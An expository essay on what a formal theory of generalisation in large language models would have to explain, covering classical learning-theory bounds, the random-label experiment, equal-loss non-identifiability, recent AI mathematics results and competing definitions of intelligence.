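# What a formal theory of generalisation in large language models would have to explain

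## How language models are trained and used, and what generalisation has meant in learning theory

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a common word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers fit the network to a very large body of writing, adjust it so that it answers questions and follows instructions, and then release it. Users give it problems that may not appear anywhere in that writing, and it often solves them. This success is called generalisation. Learning theory, the part of mathematics and computer science that studies when a rule inferred from examples also holds for new cases, has had exact theorems about it since the 1970s. These theorems fit older, simpler methods much better than they fit neural networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*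 (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes in its short history of the field that neural networks generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

### The training pipeline

Text must first be converted into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a mathematical account of the whole pipeline, gives a small example. The most frequent pair in the string abcababc is ab, and replacing it with d shortens the string to dcddc. On text from the internet, the procedure yields a vocabulary on the order of 10,000 tokens.

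Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step compares a "query" computed at each position with "keys" computed at that position and all earlier ones. It then adds a weighted average of the vectors at those positions, in which the vectors whose keys best match the query count most. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the final vector yields one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The network's adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. They are the same at every position, so one network can process texts of any length up to a fixed maximum.

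A model of next tokens is also a model of whole texts, because the probability of a sequence is exactly a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}).

In pre-training, developers look for weights that make the cross-entropy loss small. This loss is the average of −log q(actual next token | preceding tokens) over all positions in the training text, where q is the model's probability. The loss at a position is ln 4, about 1.39, if the model gives the actual token a probability of one quarter, and close to zero if that probability is close to one. Developers minimise the loss by gradient descent. They compute on a batch of text how the loss would change with each weight, move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. Meta pre-trained its Llama 3 models this way on a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens.

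Baptista and colleagues derive the loss from the aim of making the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's distribution small. The loss and the divergence differ only by a constant that does not depend on the weights, so lowering one lowers the other, and the ideal end point is a model that reproduces the conditional probabilities of the training text. The objective does not refer to solving problems. The derivation also assumes that the training sequences are i.i.d., which does not hold in practice because developers filter and deduplicate the text, and rebalance the shares of prose, code and mathematics after seeing how earlier versions of the model scored on benchmarks. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory for language models by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), lists extending learning theory to such mixed, non-i.i.d. data among the field's fundamental open problems.

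The next stage is post-training. Its simplest form keeps the cross-entropy loss but trains on a much smaller set of texts that show the behaviour developers want. Reinforcement learning changes the objective as well. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored well. The scoring procedure may be a second model that predicts human preferences, or a verifier such as a set of unit tests. Because the model now generates its own training data, the distribution of those data changes whenever its weights change.

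The weights normally stay fixed when a model is in use. A user supplies a prompt, the model gives a distribution over the next token, a sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The tokens between the prompt and the final answer may form a chain of thought. Some of them may also be calls to a tool, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, whose results the surrounding program adds to the text. A model that runs in such a loop is an agent. The program also determines which part of the accumulated text the model receives at each step, and theorists call this rule the observation function. During pre-training the model always predicts the next token from real text, whereas in use it predicts largely from its own output, including its errors.

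### The classical question

Classical learning theory deals with a much smaller problem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who uses mangoes bought earlier to predict whether a new one is good from its colour and softness. The learner receives n pairs of an input x and a label y, drawn i.i.d. from an unknown distribution D, and returns a predictor h. The true risk of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new pair from D, and its empirical error is the fraction of the n training pairs it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two.

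A predictor can have a small gap and still predict badly. One that ignores the mango and flips a coin is wrong about half the time on both old and new mangoes, so its gap is close to zero. A small gap means that the training error is a good estimate of the error on new mangoes, so a learner with both a small gap and a low training error has learned something.

To control the gap, the theory restricts the learner to a hypothesis class H, for instance all straight lines that divide the colour–softness square in two. The classical guarantee, uniform convergence, is that with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor in H has an empirical error within ε of its true risk, whatever D is. For yes/no labels, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that such a guarantee exists exactly when H has finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that predictors in H can label in every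 possible way. Thresholds on a line label everything to the left of some point "yes" and everything else "no". They can label a single input either way, but they can't label the left of two inputs "no" and the right one "yes", so their VC dimension is 1. For rectangles with sides parallel to the axes it is 4. The sample complexity of a class of VC dimension d, meaning the number of examples the guarantee requires, is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² up to a constant factor.

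In many classes d is close to the number of parameters, but the family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter and infinite VC dimension, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. For neural networks the dimension grows with the number of weights, which is why large networks are a problem for the theory.

### Description length

Another family of guarantees uses a description length for each predictor instead of a single size for the whole class. One fixes a binary code before seeing any data, giving every predictor f a description of ℓ(f) bits, and requires that the sum of 2^(−ℓ(f)) over all predictors is at most 1. Any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another meets this condition. Under it, at most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. If the code is a general programming language, the length of an object's shortest description is its Kolmogorov complexity. No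 algorithm can compute this for every object, but the length of a compressed file plus the length of its decompression program gives an upper bound. Nearly all long strings are incompressible, since the chance that n random bits have a complexity of n − k or less is at most 2^(1−k).

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the resulting guarantee in a convenient form. Suppose a fixed rule determines the labels and the n training inputs are i.i.d. from D. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor that fits all n examples and has a k-bit description has a true error of at most

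(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The proof is short. A given predictor with true error p agrees with all n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). If p is above the stated limit, that probability is below δ · 2^(−k). By the condition on the code, the sum of these bounds over all predictors, each with its own k, is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, no predictor whose true error is above its limit agrees with all n examples.

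For k = 10,000 bits, n = 1,000,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 6,931 + 4.6 and the bound is 0.0069, an error of about 0.7%. For a lookup table that uses one bit for each of the million labels, the same formula gives 69%, which is worse than a coin flip. The bound is therefore useful for a predictor that compresses the labels but not for one that memorises them, however many predictors the learner could have chosen from. The bound is looser when the predictor does not fit the training data perfectly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a version for this case, in which the true error exceeds the training error by at most the square root of (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n), for errors between 0 and 1. With the values in the first example, that is 5.9 percentage points.

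The guarantee covers only fresh inputs from D. Yang and colleagues show how little it constrains behaviour on other inputs, using the task of recognising strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Suppose a learner is trained on all binary strings of up to four symbols. The only positive cases are 01 and 0011, so a rule that lists these two strings fits perfectly, and its description can be shorter than that of the general rule. Both rules have zero error on any distribution over strings of up to four symbols, but the list wrongly rejects 000111. A learner that prefers the shortest description may well return the list, which is consistent with the theorem. The wider problem, that equal loss is compatible with different behaviour elsewhere, is called non-identifiability.

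### The random-label experiment

By the mid-2010s engineers routinely trained image classifiers with many more weights than training images, and the classifiers did well on new images. Class size could still have been the explanation if training only ever reached a small and simple part of the class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing the label of every training image with a random one. They left the network and the training settings as they were. These are their results with all explicit regularisation (devices such as penalties on large weights, meant to discourage overfitting) switched off:

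| Network and images | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy is about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound on this gap that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the images has the same value in both runs. It must be at least 90 points to hold for random labels, which makes it useless for true labels. This argument applies to bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or uniform stability. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best predictor in a class can match random labels on the given inputs, so it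 would be near its maximum here. Uniform stability measures how much swapping one training example can change the learned predictor in the worst case, and it does not depend on the labels either.

Regularisation did not explain why the networks generalised. With cropped copies of the images and a penalty on large weights, the CIFAR-10 network reached 89.05% test accuracy on true labels, only 3.3 points more than without them. On ImageNet the difference was larger, at 18 points, but the network still reached 59.80% without any regulariser, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

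None of this refuted a theorem, because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, the large networks do not meet the theorems' premises. A guarantee over all distributions was also never necessary in practice. Wilson goes further and denies that the experiment required a new theory. On this view, a flexible class does no harm if the learner has a soft preference for compressible solutions, because description-length bounds do not depend on the size of the class. Researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds of this kind for models with billions of weights. This answers the random-label puzzle as far as the bound is concerned, because a network that has found a pattern may have a short description, whereas one that has memorised random labels does not. It does not explain why the data contain patterns with short descriptions.

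### No free lunch

No learning algorithm does well on every distribution, and this can be proved. For any algorithm that learns yes/no labels, and any number m of training examples smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some predictor is perfect but the algorithm's output has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof puts all the probability on 2m inputs. The algorithm sees at most m of them, and for every way of labelling the rest, the opposite labelling fits the training data equally well. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the result for checking by computer. An older version, due to Wolpert, shows that every learner's accuracy on inputs it has not seen is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible labellings.

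Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, trace both versions to the fact that almost all labellings picked uniformly at random are incompressible. They prove that on such labels, once the dataset is large, no classifier of bounded description length can get its cross-entropy appreciably below that of guessing. Real datasets differ in that their labels can be compressed. Even convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images, could compress the labels of tabular datasets on subjects such as clicks and airline delays. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that short expressions can generate, and even GPT models with random, untrained weights showed a similar bias.

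Any explanation of generalisation therefore has to refer to both the structure of the data and the inductive bias of the learner. Saying that the network prefers simple functions is incomplete without an account of why functions that are simple in that sense are right for the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to explanations by simplicity bias. Description length depends on the choice of language, and a description-length bound is tight only when the predictors that fit the data happen to be short in the language chosen beforehand. Expecting them to be short is a substantive assumption about the world, or about how people collect data, and calling it Occam's razor does not justify it. The objection seems right, and it mainly gives theory the task of stating the assumption about text precisely enough that someone could check it.

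### What a proof would have to cover

For an ordinary network, Simon and colleagues list four ingredients that a theory has to connect: the architecture, the data, the task (the objective that training minimises) and the learning rule. All four can be inspected, but their interactions are hard to understand. A language model in use has more parts. Gan and colleagues divide its development and use into data preparation, model preparation, training, alignment, inference and evaluation, and a result about one stage does not automatically apply to the next. For example, suppose a theorem guaranteed an error of 0.7% per token. If errors were independent and a single one spoiled the answer, a solution of 1,000 tokens would be correct about once in a thousand attempts. Models do far better on long solutions, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong, and a theory would have to identify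 which and explain why.

Classical learning theory defines generalisation using one data distribution, one error measure, and the gap between training and test error. Before anything can be proved about generalisation in a language model, someone has to specify which problems count as new and how they relate to the training text, what counts as solving one, and what examples, thinking tokens and tools the model may use. The proof would then have to start from an assumption about text and account for the weights that gradient descent finds, the changes that post-training makes to them, and the answer the model reaches at the end of a chain of thought.

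## Why low test loss does not settle what a model will do

Pre-trained language models already generalise by the classical definition, because their generalisation gap is usually small. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) points out that the training text is too large for a model to fit perfectly, and that a model's loss on fresh text from the same source is typically close to its training loss. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) argues that proving that the gap is small would still leave out much of what people want explained, because models with the same test loss can behave very differently.

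### The saturation regime

After the random-label experiment, theorists concentrated on the interpolation regime, where a network fits its training data perfectly. Many other settings of its weights would fit the data equally well, so theorists ask whether the setting that training finds also has a low test loss. Reizinger and colleagues want to start from the saturation regime, named by Liu and colleagues, where the test loss has also reached its minimum. This minimum is the entropy of the text, the loss that remains even for a predictor that knows the exact probability of every token. All models at the minimum have a KL divergence of zero from the data distribution, so their losses can't be used to tell whether one will be more useful than another.

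Large models probably do not reach the minimum possible test loss exactly. The entropy of human writing, which sets this minimum, is not known precisely, and Liu and colleagues thought that reaching it on real data at scale would be computationally hard. The argument does not require models to reach it, because one version covers models that are only close to the minimum. In each version the problem is non-identifiability, which even unlimited training data would not remove. Reizinger and colleagues work through a case of each: prompts that the data distribution never produces, prompts that it produces very rarely, and networks that compute the same function with different weights.

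### Prompts that never occur in the data

The earlier strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s can also be written with a's and b's, as in aabb. They obey two rules. Each string has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the ordering rule, so no string in the language begins with it. A model can still obey the counting rule by continuing with bb, which gives three of each letter. Reizinger and colleagues use the term "rule extrapolation" for following the remaining rule in this way.

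The KL divergence between the data distribution p and a model q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all strings x. A string with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to it. Every string that begins with abaa has probability zero, so no term in the sum depends on the probabilities that the model gives to tokens after abaa. Two models can continue this prompt in opposite ways and have exactly the same divergence, and more data would not help, since the data never contain the prompt.

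Reizinger and colleagues trained a small five-layer transformer on all strings of the language up to 256 symbols long, then tested it on prompts of eight symbols. Of the 256 possible prompts, only five can begin a string of the language. They also trained two comparison models with an extra loss term on the other 251 prompts. This term trained the "adversarial" model on completions with unequal numbers of a's and b's, and the "oracle" model on completions with equal numbers.

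| Training | Validation loss | Broken prompts completed with equal numbers of a's and b's | Range over training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34–63% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The losses are close but not identical, and the oracle model, which extrapolates best, also has the lowest loss. The table therefore only illustrates the argument about KL divergence, which is exact. The 43.7% is more informative, because the ordinary training objective does not reward a model for keeping the counting rule after breaking the other one, and an untrained network scores zero. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive bias, but they do not identify the bias, and it is unreliable, since the ordinary model fails on more than half of the prompts.

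### Prompts that occur very rarely

Even if only one distribution attains the minimal loss, a model very close to the minimum can lack a property that the data distribution has. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for in-context learning. Only one distribution attains the minimum when every string has positive probability. The internet arguably contains almost every kind of string, so few prompts would have a probability of exactly zero.

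The proof uses a simplified model of text from Xie and colleagues' 2022 account of in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Each document has a hidden concept, such as nationality. Given the concept, a hidden Markov model produces the text by moving at random among unseen states and emitting a token at each step. A prompt contains n examples of one concept, separated by a delimiter token, and then a test input. For nationality, the examples might be "Gandhi was – Indian" and "Jefferson was – American", and the test input a new name. Xie and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions and for large enough n, the most probable next token under p is the correct answer.

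Reizinger and colleagues construct a distribution q that is almost equal to p and gets the answer wrong:

1. Let q agree with p everywhere except on the last token of sequences that have the form of an n-example prompt with its answer.
2. At that token, let a₁ be the probability of the correct answer under p and a₂ that of the runner-up. Under q, the correct answer gets (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 and the runner-up gets (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2, for some tiny δ. The runner-up is now the most probable token.
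3. Only sequences of this form contribute to the divergence, and the logarithm in each of their terms is at most log(2/(1 − δ)). So KL(p‖q) is at most log(2/(1 − δ)) times the probability that p produces a sequence of this form.
4. Such a sequence needs a delimiter at n exact positions. The assumptions keep the chance of moving to a delimiter below a constant c < 1 for every concept except the prompt's own, which has no weight in the mixture because the concepts form a continuum. The probability of the whole pattern is then at most cⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

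With c = 0.5 and 20 examples, at most about one document in a million has the required form, and the divergence is below roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷. With 40 examples, this bound is about a million times smaller. The distribution q gives wrong answers only after exactly n examples. Changing the answers for all longer prompts as well would add a geometric series of terms to the divergence, which could still be made as small as one likes by choosing a large n.

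The result concerns which distributions exist and gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find q. Even small transformers whose loss is only near the minimum do learn in context. The proof rules out explaining in-context learning from low loss alone, without using anything about how the network represents text or how training chose its weights.

### Equal loss, different adaptability

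Two networks can also compute the same function and respond differently to further training. Suppose a model has two weights and computes w₁ · w₂ · x. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both return x for every input. A small gradient step on a new example changes the product w₁w₂ by an amount proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). The same fine-tuning example therefore changes the second model's output about fifty times as much as the first's.

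The evidence that this matters for language models comes from Liu and colleagues. They trained networks on artificial text from sources whose exact probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model, and Meta's OPT language model restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. This told them what the minimal loss was, and so which networks had practically reached it. The networks had to fill in a masked token and not to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues then tested how useful the networks' internal vectors were for another task, such as identifying a grammatical category in the sentence's parse tree. In most of these tests they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on top. On the grammar text, where the minimal loss is 3.196, a transformer with 235 million weights gave these results:

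| Training | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Adversarial training here added an objective meant to worsen performance on the other tasks without raising the loss. In the lookup table row, which involves no trained network, the linear classifier received the exact token probabilities and did worst on both tasks despite a perfect loss. The probabilities may well contain the information the tasks need, but not in a form a linear classifier can use. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones at almost equal loss, and accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

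Liu and colleagues connect these differences with flatness. A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. They measure this by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A lower trace means a flatter minimum. On a third grammar task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial network had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. They also prove that stochastic gradient descent drifts towards flatter minima once it has reached a minimum. Because text is never fully predictable, individual batches still have nonzero gradients at a minimum, even though the average gradient there is zero. This noise moves the weights along the set of minima. The theorem assumes that the minima form a smooth surface and holds in the limit of very small steps, and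 the experiments used a different optimiser, AdamW. Liu and colleagues also prove that flatness produces useful features, but only for a one-layer transformer on strings of brackets.

Their networks had at most 730 million weights, and they acknowledge that on real text a lower pre-training loss generally goes with better performance on other tasks. A large difference in loss between two models helps predict which will perform better, but when the losses are equal, something else has to explain why one performs better.

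### The behaviours to be explained

A theorem of the form "every model with low test loss has property P" is therefore false for several of the properties that matter. A theory instead needs statements of the form "this training procedure, applied to data with this structure, usually reaches a model with property P". Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive bias to a prior distribution over the models that share the minimal loss, since training reaches some of them far more often than others. The data and the training procedure together might then determine some properties that the loss alone does not.

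A formal theory also needs a definition of P. One candidate is low loss on fresh text, which classical theory already defines. Other candidates include the following.

- Keeping to a rule on inputs that the training data exclude, as the small transformer did on 43.7% of the broken prompts.
- Combining familiar parts in new ways. In an example that Reizinger and colleagues give, Nat is Betty's granddaughter, Greg is Nat's brother and Flo is Greg's sister, and the model should infer that Flo is Betty's granddaughter.
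- Picking up a task from the prompt, as with the names and nationalities.
- Adapting to a new task after a little further training, which varied between Liu and colleagues' networks at equal loss.
- Staying on course through a very long chain of thought. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average length of the work behind each of OpenAI's recent mathematical results at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens.
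- Working with tools over a long period. An internal Anthropic model wrote out a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, as Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog by a mathematician who works with Lean, reports. The argument had been in print since 1995, but the 13 million lines of code were new.
- Solving problems that nobody had solved before.

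A theory should also predict where each of these behaviours stops. The last behaviour has the most striking evidence and is the hardest to fit into the classical definition.

### New mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems posed. Most results came from a single prompt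 to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. This makes them unusually good evidence, because a computer can check the proof and the reader need only judge whether the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The code for Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, proves a corollary in the paper and not the conjecture itself.

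These problems are hard to describe as fresh draws from the training distribution. A fresh draw has to be independent of the training sample, but people chose these problems because the existing literature, from which the training text comes, seemed to contain no answer. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, lists several solved questions in percolation theory, the study of connected clusters in random networks, that he had worked on without success in the 1990s and early 2000s.

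Assuming that pre-training worked perfectly also leads to the wrong prediction. In mathematical texts, a famous open conjecture is usually followed by a remark that it is open or by a partial result. A model that perfectly reproduced the conditional probabilities of such text would usually continue the same way. The OpenAI model produced proofs, so the explanation must include something besides accurate imitation of the text, such as the wording of the prompt, the post-training or the long chain of thought.

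The ability would barely affect test loss in any case. Suppose one document in a billion contained a proof of this kind, and a model's total loss on each such document was 10,000 higher than it could be. The average loss per document would rise by only 0.00001. As with the in-context prompts, a model could lack the ability entirely and still have almost the same test loss as a model that had it.

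Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objects that outsiders know too little to draw conclusions about generalisation. OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture, the training data or the detailed procedure, and Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, thinks the system could be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality outside mathematics. If so, the training distribution would include many machine-generated proofs, and the new problems might be much closer to it than to published writing. The proofs are still correct, but the objection limits what a theorist can infer from them about fields without a verifier, and outsiders cannot measure how far a problem lies from training data that only the developer has seen.

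Another objection is that the proofs recombine known material, with each step resembling steps in the literature and only the arrangement being new. An earlier episode gives some reason for suspicion. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* recounts. Among the 2026 results, the objection may be strongest for the proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the manuscript's stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. But they also note that it proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and they quote the mathematician Frank Calegari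 as saying that nobody had imagined a proof of this result that did not also settle the full Riemann hypothesis. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas".

The recombination view is probably right about many individual steps, as it would be for most proofs by people, but it does not remove the need for an explanation. If a proof takes 20 steps and each could use any of 1,000 known techniques, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. A model that finds a correct one after a few million tokens did not find it by trying sequences at random. The view does offer a more exact hypothesis, which is that the training distribution covers the parts and the model has learned which parts go together. If so, the model should fail when a problem needs a technique that is missing from its training text. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI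 posted no result would be a good test of this.

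## Stating the goal as performance over a range of tasks

Since models with the same test loss can behave very differently, a theory needs another way to state what it should explain. One option is to score models on tasks instead of text. If f(t) is a model's performance on task t, between 0 and 1, and w(t) is the task's weight, the score is the sum of w(t) · f(t) over all tasks. Several of the best-known proposals use this form or a close variant, and they differ mainly in where the weights come from.

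A model's score depends heavily on how the tasks are weighted. OpenAI's model scores about 0.06 with equal weights on the mathematics problems that OpenAI posed, if only full solutions count, but it would presumably score close to 1 with equal weights on school arithmetic.

### All computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, include every task that a computer could pose. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, with total rewards never above 1. A language model fits this scheme if the prompt is the observation, the answer is the action and a verifier supplies the reward. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Its universal intelligence is

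Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment of 10 bits has weight 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about one millionth. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply.

The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. An agent that only records which action paid off after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. A gigantic table of prepared answers could also score highly, and Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well an agent performs. They leave out computing cost for a similar reason, since nobody would call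 a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

The main objection concerns the machine that runs the programs. Changing it changes K by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that translates between the two machines. For pure prediction this adds only a bounded number of errors. In the formula for Υ, however, an interpreter of 100 bits can change the relative weights of environments by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a bad choice of machine can make the ranking meaningless:

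1. Take any computable policy, however foolish.
2. Construct an environment that behaves like the original weighted mixture of environments while the agent follows this policy, but pays nothing for ever after the first departure from it.
3. Choose a universal machine that gives this environment almost all the weight.
4. As long as following the policy promises a reward above some tiny ε, any departure promises less than ε. The best agent under the new machine therefore copies the foolish policy.

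With suitable machines, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the agent that was best under the original machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. In 2007, Legg and Hutter answered this kind of worry by allowing only simple machines, and they expected the choice among those to matter little for very capable agents. They may be right, but nobody has found an agreed criterion for the simplest machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

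A theory of language models also faces a more practical problem. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so failing at it has no more noticeable an effect on the score than failing at rare proofs does on test loss. The exact score also cannot be computed, only approached in the limit, so Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

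### Skill relative to knowledge and practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is the wrong thing to measure, because unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can produce high skill with almost no generalisation. Chollet's measure is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In outline, it is an average over a chosen scope of tasks of

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

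Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, experience is what it learned from practice, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice. The formal version expresses all three using description lengths. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same puzzles, each starting with 1,000 bits of relevant knowledge. If one needs 9,000 bits of relevant experience and the other needs 999,000, the first is a hundred times as efficient, because its priors and experience total 10,000 bits rather than 1,000,000.

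The measure is hard to apply to a language model whose weights no longer change. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines a related efficiency as the useful structure gained per unit of energy dissipated. A deployed system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero under this definition, and the paper adds a separate quantity for what the system can already do. For language models, one could count in-context learning as acquiring skill. The pre-training text would then be part of the priors, and any of it relevant to the task would lower the score, so an evaluator would need access to that text.

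Critics also doubt the ARC-AGI benchmarks of abstract visual puzzles, the usual test of the measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the benchmarks may show aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This objection applies more to the test than to the definition, which works with any scope of tasks but requires someone to choose that scope. The measure also leaves out how much computation a system uses. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reads the measure as comparing systems under unlimited data and computation. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a variant whose denominator adds up the costs of data, energy, development and time, which requires a common unit for all four.

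Efficiency is probably the right goal for explaining how a model adapts to an unfamiliar puzzle. It is less suitable for explaining how a model finds a new proof, because the proof is just as correct if the model had to read an enormous amount of mathematics first.

### Average performance on chosen tasks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to replace intelligence with generality, defined as average performance f(t) on tasks t drawn from a distribution Q. They reject two other assumptions that often accompany this one, "stability", that a fixed list of tasks will remain representative, and "realism", that a single hidden trait produces the scores. In their example, engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who optimises only for handball and badminton gets a robot that fails at polo, and one who looks for a general "athletic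 intelligence" finds no single quantity that serves all three games.

A random sample of 400 tasks estimates this average with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. But two models with the same average can fail on different tasks, one on the easiest and the other on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore also plot success against difficulty, compute the spread S of this curve, and take 1/S as a direct measure of generality. Taken alone, 1/S can rank a model as less general even though it solves strictly more tasks. If a model solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing harder, their formula gives S² = H³/12, so 1/S falls from 3.5 for H = 1 to 1.2 for H = 2.

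They also connect generality with learning theory, through a theorem that training on n tasks instead of one tightens a generalisation bound by a factor of about √n. With 100 tasks, the bound is about ten times tighter. The guarantee applies to tasks from Q, but the definition does not specify Q. Dhar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because evaluators can update a diverse and representative sample of tasks as uses change. That works for comparing products, but a theorist needs to know what makes a sample representative, since a guarantee for one Q need not hold for another.

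### Unseen concepts and new combinations

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, starts from examples and not from rewards. Given a set S of things that exemplify a concept, a system should produce a set Ŝ of further things that exemplify it. Let F be a family of distinguishers, each of which gives every item a score between 0 and 1, and let σ combine the scores of a set, for instance by averaging. The system is ε-intelligent for the concept if

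|σ(scores of S) − σ(scores of Ŝ)| ≤ ε for every distinguisher in F.

Suppose S contains ten correctly solved equations, the only distinguisher checks correctness, and σ is the average. A model that produces nine correct solutions out of ten has a difference of 0.1. A program that returns the ten original equations has a difference of 0, which is a perfect score. Ng accepts that memorisation can qualify as intelligence and treats learning efficiency separately.

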